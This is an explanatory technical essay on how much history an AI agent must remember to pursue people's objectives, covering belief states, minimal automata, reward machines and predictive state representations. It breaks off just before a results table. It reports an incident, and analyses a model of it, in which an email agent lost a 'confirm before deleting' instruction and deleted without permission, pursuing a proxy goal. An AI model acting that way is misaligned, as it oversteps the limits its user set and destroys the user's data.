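# What an agent must remember about the past to pursue the objective people hold

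## Histories, memory and objectives

An artificial agent is a computer system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, usually to carry out a task for people. Its history is the full sequence of its observations and actions so far. The history grows with every step, so in practice agents act on a summary of it, called their memory. Most research on agent memory is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. This research covers what the summary must contain and what happens when it contains too little or too much.

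Suppose an assistant sorting a person's inbox has been told to suggest deletions but delete nothing until the person confirms. The person reads the suggestions and answers "yes". The inbox holds the same messages just before and just after that answer, but the assistant should delete only after it. To do what the person asked, the assistant must therefore remember one bit, which records whether the person has confirmed. In February 2026 the researcher Summer Yue reported, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that her email agent had lost such an instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the failure in an experiment.

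### The basic terms

Write oₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action that the agent then takes. The history at step t is

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

A state is a description of the world at one moment. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability; it may look at the state, at the whole history or at a memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, set out the standard model that joins these pieces, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that attaches a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, which is at most 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

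r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% of what it would count for now.

Something is Markovian if it depends on the past only through the current state. In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward are both Markovian. An agent that sees the state then doesn't need memory, because at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. The inbox case is not a Markov decision process if "state" means the contents of the inbox.

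The objective is how the people the agent serves actually rank whole courses of events, whether or not anyone has written that ranking down. A reward function is one attempt to write it down, step by step. An agent that in effect works towards a different ranking pursues a proxy objective.

Memory, finally, is a summary that the agent rebuilds at each step from its old value and the newest event:

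m′ = U(m, a, o′),

where m is the old memory, a the latest action, o′ the observation that followed, and U the update rule. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly this definition, except that they also allow random updates. Their illustration is a chatbot whose user says "yes". The word means something only in the light of the conversation so far, so the chatbot has to carry forward a record of such things as what the user wants and what the two have already mentioned.

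Since U works only from the old memory and the newest event, no later step can recover what an earlier one dropped unless a later event reveals it again. The rule must therefore keep a fact before the agent needs it. Language-model agents are under the same constraint. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the model accepts only a limited amount of input at once, however much disk space the agent has. When the agent's record grows too long, the agent replaces it with a shorter text and from then on sends the model only that text. Engineers call this compaction.

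An agent that has been through thirty events, each of ten possible kinds, has one of 10³⁰ possible histories. A twenty-bit memory has only about a million possible values, so many histories must share a value. Whether that does any harm depends on which histories are merged. A memory is sufficient if the agent can pursue the objective as well with it as with the full history. The full history is always sufficient, but it grows with every event. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) separates the question of whether a memory is sufficient from the problems of finding the best policy for a given update rule and finding the best update rule for a memory of a given size.

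### Two reasons to remember

An agent may need memory because the world hides facts that the past revealed. The usual model is the partially observed Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took over from operations research for use in artificial intelligence. The world still has a state s, but the agent receives only an observation whose probability depends on s. What the agent can work out is its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history:

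b(s) = P(s | h).

The belief is itself a memory, with Bayes' rule as its update. After an action a and an observation o′, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

P(o′ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the results are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

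The tiger problem, as described in the software documentation on R-universe, is a small example. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and treasure is behind the other. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the wrong door 15% of the time. Opening the treasure door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one growl from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 points on average. After two growls from the left, the belief is about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door would gain about 6.7 points on average. Until a door opens, the belief depends only on the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right, so the agent can remember that one whole number instead of the entire history.

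Few problems let an agent compress its history so well. A belief has one entry for every hidden state, and a world with twenty unknown yes-or-no facts has about a million hidden states. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action, but *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing it exactly is impractical, and that deep reinforcement learning methods instead learn to compress the history into a vector of numbers.

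An agent may also need to remember the past when nothing about the present is hidden, because the objective may depend on what happened earlier. Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2012), in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, study agents that see the state completely but earn rewards according to the sequence of states they have passed through. If only the first arrival at a goal counts, the agent needs at most one extra bit to record whether it has been there before. If the reward depends on whether some condition held exactly k steps ago, the agent needs k bits, because each of the last k answers will affect a later reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office only if it has broken no decoration on the way, so its position at the office door does not alone determine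 whether it has earned the reward.

Better sensors help only with hidden facts about the present. A camera behind the two doors would make the tiger agent's memory useless, but a camera that shows only the present can't reveal whether the goal has been reached before, unless somebody left a mark. A designer can add "goal already reached" to the state. Gretton and colleagues use this approach, translating each of their problems into an ordinary Markov decision process with extra information in its states. That extra information is still a memory of the past, and the designer has to choose what it includes.

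The confirmation bit in the inbox case is of this kind. The assistant saw the "yes" arrive, so it has no probabilities to weigh and only needs to remember what it saw. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) draws the same contrast for an agent that sees every symbol from a hidden automaton (a device that steps between a finite number of states). The automaton's current state is a fixed function of the symbols so far, and the agent's task is to compute that state and remember it. Both reasons can also apply at once. For example, an assistant that is unsure whether an earlier "fine" was a confirmation needs a probability that it was.

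### Predicting, scoring and choosing

An agent can use memory to predict the next observations, to score a course of events according to the objective, and to choose actions. These uses can require remembering very different amounts of the past.

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) measure how far back scoring, prediction and action each reach. The reach of scoring is the smallest n such that the last n steps give the same expected reward as the full history. They define the reach of prediction and of action similarly. The table shows some of their results for an episode of T steps.

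| Task | Steps needed to score | Steps needed to predict the next observation | Steps needed to act well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Markov decision process | at most 1 | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| One score at the end, the sum of a mark for each step | T | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Each reward arrives n steps late | n | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Each action takes effect n steps late | n | n | n |

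The second row is surprising. Suppose a person grades the assistant at the end of the day by adding up a mark for each message. Working out the grade requires a record of the whole day, but the assistant can sort the next message well without one, because the marks it has already earned are the same whichever action it takes. This works because the grade is a plain sum and the next message depends only on the current situation. In the last row, the agent has to remember which of its actions have not yet taken effect.

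Ni and colleagues also prove a general bound. Among the best policies, the one that looks back least never needs to look back further than the longer of the other two reaches:

reach of action ≤ max(reach of scoring, reach of prediction).

An agent may need to remember something from far back without needing much memory. In one of the mazes they analyse, the agent sees a colour at the start, walks down a corridor, and at the junction must choose the goal of the same colour. If the corridor is 100 steps long, the agent must remember the colour for 100 steps, but if there are only two colours, it needs to store only one bit.

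A later result compares what memories must hold, however far back they reach. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that a memory that can be used to predict the next observation and the expected reward can also be used to predict its own next value, and that this in turn is enough to determine the long-run value of every action. The reverse implications do not hold in general, so a memory can be good enough for choosing actions but useless for predicting what the agent will see. Without the reward condition, the theorem does not guarantee that a memory built to predict observations holds what the agent needs to pursue the objective.

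Kar and colleagues take this as a reason to skip prediction. Accurate forecasts may need a large memory that is hard to learn. To predict tomorrow's mail, an assistant would have to model everyone who writes to its user, but the confirmation rule requires only one bit. Kar and colleagues instead adjust the update rule and the policy together to raise reward. On five test tasks, their method did better than two methods that learn a memory of similar size by prediction. When the reward function is incomplete, though, this training gives the agent no reason to keep a fact that matters to people but never affects the reward.

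### How a memory fails

If two histories lead to the same memory value, the agent must treat them alike, because its policy depends only on that value. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) describes the simplest version, perceptual aliasing, in which different situations produce the same observation and an agent without memory cannot find the best policy. In the inbox case, if the memory lacks the confirmation bit and the assistant deletes with probability q, it wrongly deletes with probability q when it lacks permission, and wrongly fails to delete with probability 1 − q when it has permission. Training can change q, but the two error rates add up to one however the model is trained and however capable it is. If most training sessions contained a confirmation, q will probably end up high, and the assistant will in effect pursue the proxy objective of an empty inbox.

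Merging two histories does no harm when the same action is right in both. For example, the assistant can safely forget whether the person wrote "yes" or "go ahead".

A memory can also hold too much. Suppose it records the hour of the day, and in the training sessions people always happened to confirm in the afternoon. A policy that deletes in the afternoon then gets as much reward in training as one that waits for permission, but it will delete without permission on the first afternoon when none comes. This is spurious conditioning, meaning behaviour that depends on features of the past that are irrelevant to both the objective and what will happen. In principle, extra detail never lowers the best result an agent can reach, since a policy can ignore it, but an agent learning from limited data can mistake coincidences for rules. Extra detail also adds computation, and Gretton and colleagues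 compare translations partly by how many irrelevant distinctions between histories each leaves for the planning algorithm to handle.

An agent can score well despite either failure. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, the agent has to steer a hidden automaton into a target state. The experimenters know the automaton's true state at every step, so they can measure the reward separately from whether the agent's network encodes that state. The two measurements diverge, and a stronger training method only partly reduces the divergence.

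### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof can show that a given memory fails to distinguish histories that a given objective treats differently, and the result applies to every agent with that memory. But the proof requires an exact statement of the objective. Whether people's objectives depend on the past, and on which parts of it, is an empirical question. Studies of how people judge events are directly relevant, although a person's stated judgment of a described case may differ from what they would want from an assistant.

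Work on learning methods can show that an agent can learn a suitable memory that nobody designed by hand, at least on the tasks tested. Spurious conditioning depends on the data and the learner, so only experiments can show how common it is. The most informative experiments change the available history and hold everything else fixed. Records of real use prove that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but they are weaker evidence of its cause, because usually nobody has rerun the session with the missing instruction restored.

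## The smallest memory that can score an objective

A proof about memory needs an exact objective, so suppose someone has written one down as a rule R that assigns every history h a score R(h). The score may be a number or a verdict such as "acceptable" or "broken". The agent, or a program that monitors it, must be able to state the current score at every step from memory alone. Automata theory gives the exact size of the smallest memory that can do this.

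### When two histories can share a memory value

A continuation w is a sequence of further events, and hw is the history h with w added at the end. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

R(hw) = R(h′w) for every continuation w.

The empty continuation counts too, so equivalent histories also have the same current score. The relation sorts all histories into separate classes. Two histories belong to different classes if even one continuation would score differently after one than after the other.

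John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that these classes are the smallest possible memory. Their theorem covers rules with two verdicts, but the same argument works for any set of scores.

A correct memory must have at least as many values as there are classes. Suppose the memory has the same value after h as after h′. Each update depends only on the old value and the newest event, so the values remain equal after any continuation w. The agent must then state the same score after hw as after h′w. If that score is always right, h and h′ are equivalent. Histories from different classes must therefore have different values.

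The classes also work as a memory: an agent can store only the class of its history. It can still state the score, because all members of a class have the same score. When an event e arrives, the agent can find the new class without knowing which member of the old class its history was, because if h and h′ are equivalent, then so are he and h′e. Continuing he with w is the same as continuing h with ew, the same holds for h′, and h and h′ agree on every continuation.

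The smallest memory therefore has one value for each class, and any two memories of that size differ only in how they name the values. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite memory can score the objective.

The size of the smallest sufficient memory depends little on the length of the history. Suppose an agent reads a binary number digit by digit and must always know whether the number so far is divisible by three. Appending a digit d turns the number n into 2n + d, so the agent needs to remember only the remainder of n after division by three, which has three possible values however many digits the agent has read.

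### The confirmation rule

For the email assistant's instruction, three kinds of event matter: the person confirms, the person revokes an earlier confirmation, or the assistant deletes something. A deletion breaks the rule unless a confirmation is in force, and once broken, the rule stays broken. Histories therefore fall into three classes: those where the rule is unbroken and a confirmation is in force, those where it is unbroken and no confirmation is in force, and those where it is broken.

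| Class of the history so far | After "confirm" | After "revoke" | After "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not authorised | Authorised | Not authorised | Violated |
| Authorised | Authorised | Not authorised | Authorised |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The memory must distinguish "not authorised", "authorised" and "violated". The first two lead to different verdicts if the assistant deletes something next, and "violated" already has a different verdict from both. The memory can omit everything else about the history, including how often the person confirmed and what the assistant deleted. An assistant that only has to choose its next action may need to remember even less, since nothing it does can repair a permanent violation.

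Some people would mean the same instruction more strictly, with each confirmation covering only one deletion. The assistant then has to track how many confirmations are unused. If i + 1 deletions follow, the last one breaks the rule after a history with i unused confirmations, but not after a history with more than i. Each count is therefore a separate class, and because there are infinitely many counts, no finite memory is enough.

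In practice, an assistant that writes the count as a binary number needs only about 20 bits for a million unused confirmations. A designer can also cap the count at K, so that further confirmations add nothing. There are then K + 2 classes, one for each count from 0 to K and one for "violated". If people hold the uncapped rule, an assistant that follows the capped one will sometimes ask for permission it already has, but it will never delete without permission, because its count is never higher than the true one. If the memory instead recorded "K or more" and never counted down from there, the assistant would sometimes delete without permission.

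The wording of the rule can greatly change the size of the memory. If each confirmation names one of n messages and stays in force, there is one class for each set of messages the person might have approved, which gives 2ⁿ classes, plus "violated".

### Finding the classes

If a designer already has a finite automaton that scores the objective correctly, even one with more states than it needs, partition refinement can reduce it to the smallest one without checking infinitely many continuations. The procedure first groups the automaton's states by their current score. It then splits a group whenever some event would take two of its members into different groups, and repeats this until no group splits.

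Suppose a designer has given the assistant five memory states: never confirmed, confirmed, revoked, violated before any confirmation, and violated after a revocation. Grouping them by current verdict puts the first three together and the last two together. The event "delete" then separates "confirmed" from "never confirmed" and "revoked", because a deletion leaves the rule unbroken only in the confirmed state. The next round splits no groups. "Never confirmed" and "revoked" both lead to "confirmed" after a confirmation and to a violation after a deletion, and both stay in their shared group after a revocation. This leaves the three classes in the table.

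After k rounds, two states are in the same group exactly when no continuation of up to k events separates them. Each round that changes the grouping adds at least one group, so an automaton with N states needs at most N − 1 such rounds. When the procedure stops, no continuation of any length separates two states in the same group.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues turned automata of this kind into a way of writing reward functions for learning agents. Their reward machine consists of:

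- a finite set U of machine states, one of which, u₀, is the starting state;
- a set F of terminal states, which end the task;
- a transition function δᵤ, which determines the next machine state from the current one and the events just detected;
- a function δᵣ, which assigns to each machine state the reward function that applies while the machine is in it.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ gives a single number for the current machine state and the latest events. A separate labelling function L supplies those events to the machine. When action a takes the world from state s to state s′, L(s, a, s′) is the set of events that have just occurred.

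Written this way, the confirmation rule needs only two machine states if each wrong deletion subtracts one point when it happens and has no further effect. The machine has to track whether a confirmation is in force, but it doesn't need to remember violations it has already penalized. Toro Icarte and colleagues note more generally that attaching numbers to transitions instead of states sometimes lets a machine use fewer states.

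Labelling is difficult in such a case. Somebody has to decide whether a reply of "fine" counts as a confirmation, and the machine will process a wrong label as if it were correct. Each label also describes only one step, so if "yes" is a confirmation only when it answers the assistant's question, the machine needs another state to record that a question is unanswered.

An agent that sees the state of the world but not the state of the machine may face rewards that depend on the past. The remedy is to combine the two. In the combined process, a state is a pair (s, u), and the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is

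p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The world changes as before, and the machine state updates according to what happened. The machine state u and the latest step determine the reward, so the reward is Markovian again. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any policy for the combined process earns the same expected discounted return in the original task, so every standard learning algorithm applies. However, the combined problem is larger, since a world with 1,000 states and a machine with three make up to 3,000 pairs.

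An agent that knows the machine can partly offset this by learning more from each real step. After the step, it can compute the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every other machine state. For example, an assistant that deletes a message with permission can also learn from that step what penalty the deletion would have brought without permission. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, still converges to an optimal policy when it trains on these extra examples.

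A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on the past only through finitely many regular classes of history, meaning classes that a finite automaton can recognise. These rewards can encode sequences, loops, conditions and standing prohibitions. A reward machine can't express rewards that require unbounded counting, such as the version of the confirmation rule with one deletion per confirmation and no cap. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of rewarding an agent for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right. Giving two people equal numbers of turns over an unlimited time also requires unbounded counting.

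### From temporal formulas to machines

Reward machines date from 2018, but the idea of adding just enough history to the state is older. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wanted to reward a robot for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it, perhaps within the last k steps. They wrote such conditions in a temporal logic of the past, a formal language with operators like "previously", "once" and "since". Their algorithm then added the necessary history to each state.

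It did so by working backwards from what must be true now to what must have been true one step earlier. Under the confirmation rule, for example, the assistant is authorised if there has been no revocation since the last confirmation. That holds now if the person has just confirmed, or if it held one step ago and the person has not just revoked. The assistant therefore needs to store only the confirmation bit to apply this test at every step.

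Bacchus and colleagues also showed that an instruction to achieve a goal can mean many different objectives. The agent might earn a reward at every step at which the goal holds, only the first time it holds, at every step from then on, or at most once every k steps. The first of these needs no memory, and the next two need one bit. For the last, the agent can store the number of steps since the goal last held and stop counting beyond k, which takes k + 1 values. A reward that depends on what was true exactly k steps ago needs k bits, or 2ᵏ values. These last two rules sound similar and cover the same span of time, but at k = 20 the once-every-k-steps rule needs 21 memory values and the other needs about a million.

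Thiébaux and colleagues built the first reported software for solving such problems and compared several ways of adding the history. The simplest method records whether each part of each reward formula is currently true. It is quick to construct but keeps many distinctions that never affect a reward. Another method removes these distinctions in advance, but in the worst case doing so takes time exponential in the length of the formulas. Bacchus and colleagues had designed this second method to produce the smallest possible result, but the experiments raised doubts about whether it always does.

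Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, state that an earlier construction doesn't give the smallest extended process. Theirs does, by translating each rule into an automaton and minimising it. Their logic covers all regular rules, whereas the earlier logic of the past misses some simple ones. For instance, the earlier logic can't describe histories of even length in which some condition holds at every step, although an automaton needs only a few states for this. Their construction also lets a designer add a new rule without redoing the old ones, which helps because the number of combinations multiplies with each rule. Ten independent rules with three classes each have up to 59,049 joint classes, but an agent can store the ten separately in 20 bits.

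One of their examples, in which a robot must have permission before it enters a restricted area, is close to the inbox case. Their formula, read literally, requires a new permission for each entry and does not let unused permissions accumulate, so it is the one-deletion-per-confirmation rule with a cap of one. By the count above, this rule needs three classes.

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in the same year. These let designers write the automaton directly instead of deriving it from logic, and let learning algorithms use its structure. The original definition attached a reward function to each transition, but the 2022 journal version needs fewer functions because it attaches one to each state.

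Later work has made the scores finer. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) replaces true-or-false formulas with ones that measure how far a condition holds, so the agent receives feedback throughout a long task instead of only at the end. In its experiments, agents trained with graded rewards did at least as well as those trained with true-or-false rewards, and better in some environments. Finer scores can never reduce the memory that scoring requires, because they must distinguish every pair of histories that a true-or-false verdict distinguishes, and may distinguish more.

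### How the environment reduces the requirement

The definition of equivalence covers every continuation, including ones that can't happen. But in a known environment, two histories that end in the same state of the world need separate memory values only if some possible continuation distinguishes them. Memory doesn't need to separate histories that end in visibly different states, because the agent can see the difference.

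Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two conditions, p and q. The agent earns a reward whenever q holds now and p held two steps ago, so in general it has to remember recent values of p. But in their environment, neither action has any effect once p is true and q is false. From then on, q can never become true and the agent cannot earn the reward, so the more careful translation stops tracking the past.

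A mail program could also remove the assistant's need for any memory to follow the confirmation rule. If the program disables the delete button until the person confirms, the assistant can't violate the rule, and the button shows whether a confirmation is in force. But an assistant designed for this program would be unsafe in one whose delete button always works.

A designer can also ignore futures that a good policy would avoid, which can make the memory smaller still. Gretton and colleagues distinguish methods that keep enough history for every future reachable under any policy from methods that can drop facts about situations too risky for a good policy to enter. A program that monitors an agent needs the first kind of method, because it must also score bad behaviour.

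### A minimal memory for a world with hidden modes

*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies refinement to a partly hidden world. Each state consists of an observation, which the agent sees, and a mode, which it doesn't. The observations form an ordinary Markov process that the mode does not influence. Each visible move also rearranges the modes by a fixed permutation, so no two modes become the same one. Rewards can depend on the mode. An agent that knows the starting mode and the permutations can therefore work out the current mode from what it has seen, but it may not need to know the mode exactly.

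For each observation, Zhang and colleagues group the modes that give the same average reward for every action. They then split a group whenever a possible move would take two of its members into different groups. The final grouping is the stable quotient. They prove that the observation and the current group together form an ordinary Markov decision process, and that its best achievable value is the same as if the agent could see the mode. Any other grouping that preserves the rewards and moves exactly must separate every pair of modes that this one separates.

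Because the agent sees the observation, it can reuse the same memory values at different observations. To track its group, it needs only as many values as there are groups at the observation with the most groups. Zhang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for any optimal agent with finite memory, however it organises that memory. The bound requires that the agent can reach every group at that observation and that no two of those groups share a best action. The agent must also know its starting group, since otherwise it generally has to keep a probability for each group.

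In one test, the world had nine observations and 24 modes, making 216 states. Each mode paired one of three values that mattered with one of eight that never did. Refinement reduced the 216 states to 25 groups, with no loss in the best achievable value. Zhang and colleagues then tried merging each remaining pair of groups at the same observation, and all 24 merges made the reward or the transitions inconsistent within the merged group.

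The other test was about order. The agent goes round two loops in random order, nine times in total on average, and must then name which of three groups it is in. One loop swaps the agent between groups 1 and 2, and the other cycles it from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Starting from group 1, the swap followed by the cycle leads to group 3, but the cycle followed by the swap leads back to group 1. Agents with different memories learned the task with the same algorithm. The third column below covers histories that contain the same loops as another history but in an order that leads to a different answer.

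| What the agent remembers | Correct answers | Correct when only the order differs | Memory values in use when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current observation | 35% | 34% | 1 |
| How often it took each loop | 54% | 34% | 267 |
| The full sequence of loops | 69% | 50% | 1,005 |
| The exact mode, including irrelevant detail | 100% | 100% | 48 |
| The current group | 100% | 100% | 3 |

The agent that counted loops used 267 memory values and still did no better than guessing when only the order differed, because its memory merged the histories it had to tell apart. The full sequence contains the answer, but the learner rarely met the same long sequence twice and had to learn each one separately. The comparison somewhat favors the agent that tracked groups, which began with 216 calibration interactions (the match with the 216 states is a coincidence). During these, the simulator could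 keep restoring the same hidden mode for repeated measurements, which few real settings allow.

The class of problems is also narrow. Every move only permutes the modes, so no move can take two different groups to the same one and then return to the same observation, which would make the agent's earlier situation irrelevant. The confirmation rule needs such a move, because a confirmation leaves the assistant authorised whether or not it was authorised before. The rule therefore falls outside the class, although ordinary partition refinement handles it easily. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as checks of the theory under known assumptions, not as evidence that other partly hidden problems have a small exact memory.

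Their negative result about learning from records uses two worlds, each with one observation, two actions and two modes that never change. In one world, neither action ever earns a reward. In the other, the second action earns a reward in one of the modes. The smallest memory has one value in the first world and two in the second. If whoever produced the records always chose the first action, the records from both worlds are identical, and no method can determine from them which memory is needed, however long they are. The same impossibility holds for any wider class of problems that includes these two simple worlds. Similarly, logs from an email assistant that never deleted anything without permission contain no evidence of how people would judge such a deletion.

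## Why a memory that predicts every observation can still miss the objective

Designers often build an agent's memory before anyone has written down the objective. A natural choice is a memory that lets the agent predict what it will observe, because the agent can learn and check such a memory using its own records. But even if every prediction is correct, the memory can omit a fact that the objective depends on.

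### Memories made of predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed a memory made entirely of predictions. A test t is a sequence of future actions and observations, and p(t | h) is the probability of seeing those observations, in that order, if the agent takes those actions after history h. For the email assistant, "delete the newsletter, then receive a complaint" is a test. A predictive state lists the probabilities of a few chosen tests, from which the agent can compute the probability of every other test.

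One example is a world with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the agent one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. The action "reset" sends it to the far right. The agent observes 1 if it resets when it is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise. A reset straight after another reset always gives 1. After one or two floats, the probability of seeing 1 on a reset is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A record of only the last k steps is not enough to make these predictions, whatever k is, because k floats in a row look the same however many floats came before them. It is enough to store five probabilities, which are the chances of seeing 1 if the agent resets now or after one, two, three or four more floats. When the agent floats, each probability moves up one place in the list, and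 the agent computes the new last one from the old five.

Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, showed how to find the number of tests that any system needs. They put all test probabilities in an infinite table, with a row for every history and a column for every test. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is k, the designer can choose k such columns, and their tests q₁, …, qₖ are the core tests. The predictive state is then

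p(Q | h) = [p(q₁ | h), …, p(qₖ | h)],

and every other test has a fixed list of weights w(t) with

p(t | h) = p(Q | h) · w(t).

The weights do not depend on the history. After action a and observation o, the agent updates each core probability by

p(qᵢ | hao) = [p(Q | h) · w(aoqᵢ)] / [p(Q | h) · w(ao)].

The numerator is the old probability of seeing o and then passing the test qᵢ, and the denominator is the old probability of seeing o. The agent therefore needs only the old predictive state and the newest event, as the definition of a memory requires.

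If the world has hidden states, each test also has an outcome vector, which lists the probability that the test succeeds from each hidden state. Littman and colleagues find core tests by extending tests one step at a time. They keep a test only if its outcome vector is not a weighted sum of the outcome vectors of the tests already kept. They prove that a world with n hidden states never needs more than n core tests, so a predictive state is never longer than a belief state. It can be shorter, and Singh and colleagues describe a system with three core tests that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce.

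The rank is how many numbers the memory holds, not how many values those numbers can take. In the floating example, the five probabilities take infinitely many combinations of values, one for each number of floats since the last reset. A predictive state that uses formulas other than weighted sums sometimes needs far fewer tests. For example, when the agent sees only one bit of a rotating row of k bits, a predictive state based on weighted sums needs 2ᵏ tests, but a nonlinear one needs only k + 1.

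Littman and colleagues set out only to predict the system, not to control it, and accordingly gave reward no place in their model.

### Causal states

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young, working on the same problem, introduced what became known as causal states in 1989. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) later proved the main properties of these states in *Computational Mechanics*. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future. Causal states are the Myhill–Nerode classes with the probabilities of future observations in place of the score.

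Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states share the main properties of those classes. An agent can compute its new causal state from the old one and the newest observation, and no smaller memory predicts as well. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) explains that any other memory that predicts equally well divides the causal states more finely. The original theory covers systems that produce observations without input. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes the corresponding construction for systems with inputs, such as an agent's actions.

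A series of fair coin tosses has one causal state, because no record of past tosses improves the forecast of the next. The smallest memory for prediction therefore has one value. But if a person has asked an agent to stop tossing after the third head, the agent must count heads, and its memory needs at least three values before it stops, for zero, one and two heads.

This is consistent with a well-known theorem that may seem to rule it out. As *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* recounts, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick showed that, whatever the loss function, an agent can carry out the best strategy from a sufficient statistic alone. A sufficient statistic is a summary that loses no information about some unknown quantity, and the theorem applies to losses that depend only on the agent's choice and that quantity. If the unknown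 quantity is the future tosses, the theorem covers an agent paid for good forecasts but not the agent that must stop after the third head, because that agent's loss also depends on past tosses.

### Which rewards a predictive state can represent

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, worked out when a predictive state is enough to compute the reward. Their simplest counterexample is a world with many hidden states but only one possible observation. The agent can predict every observation with certainty, so its predictive state never changes. The reward can still vary, because it depends on the hidden state, which the agent's actions change.

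For instance, suppose a button toggles a lamp in a closed room. The lamp starts off, and the agent cannot see it but earns a point for every step the lamp is on. An agent with one bit of memory can press the button once and then leave it alone. An agent that remembers only its predictive state must press with the same probability at every step, so in the long run the lamp is on at most half the time.

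The general condition follows from a short calculation. Let b(h) be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let Rₐ be the column of rewards for action a, with one entry for each hidden state. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the outcome vectors of the core tests. Then

expected reward = b(h)Rₐ and predictive state = b(h)U.

If the agent computes the reward as a weighted sum of its core probabilities, with weights w, it gets b(h)Uw. This equals the expected reward for every possible belief exactly when

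Rₐ = Uw for some w.

In other words, the reward column for each action must be a weighted sum of the core tests' outcome vectors. This always holds when there are as many core tests as hidden states, but it can fail when there are fewer, which is also when a predictive state saves the most space.

When the condition fails, Baisero and Amato choose the weights w that minimize the squared error between Uw and Rₐ. The product Uw gives a reward for each hidden state, so a designer can see what the agent is now working towards.

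### The load/unload corridor

Baisero and Amato's main example is a corridor of five cells. The agent picks up items at the left end, where the supply is unlimited, and drops them at the right end, carrying only one at a time. It observes "loading" at the left end, "unloading" at the right end and "travel" in between, but never observes whether it is carrying anything. Five cells, each with or without a load, make ten hidden states, which they number from 0 to 9.

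The agent earns 1 point when it acts in state 1, where it is at the left end without a load and picks up an item, or in state 8, where it is at the right end with a load and drops it. The best plan is to shuttle between the ends, which earns a point every four steps.

The rank is five. The table gives the result of each core test from each cell, where 1 means success, followed by the rewards.

| | Left end | Second cell | Middle | Fourth cell | Right end |
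|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a load / without | 0 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 6 / 7 | 8 / 9 |
| Go left, see "loading" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right, see "travel" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right, see "unloading" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right, see "travel"; go left, see "loading" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go left, see "travel"; go right, see "travel" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True reward with a load / without | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
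| Closest reward the predictive state allows | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each test has a single entry per cell because the load affects neither how the agent moves nor what it sees. Adding and subtracting the five test rows can produce any pattern across the cells. For example, the second test row minus the first is 1 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. The predictive state can therefore represent exactly those rewards that depend only on the cell. The true reward also depends on the load, so the closest reward the state can represent averages the two values in each cell, which gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 at the left end and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 at the right.

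Under this substitute reward, the agent earns half a point for every step it spends at either end and nothing for crossing the corridor, so the best plan is to go to one end and stay there. Under the true reward, an agent that stays at one end can earn at most one more point, because nothing further happens after it picks up an item at the left end or drops one at the right.

Baisero and Amato computed the best plan for each reward, then ran both plans and a policy of random moves for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table shows the average discounted totals.

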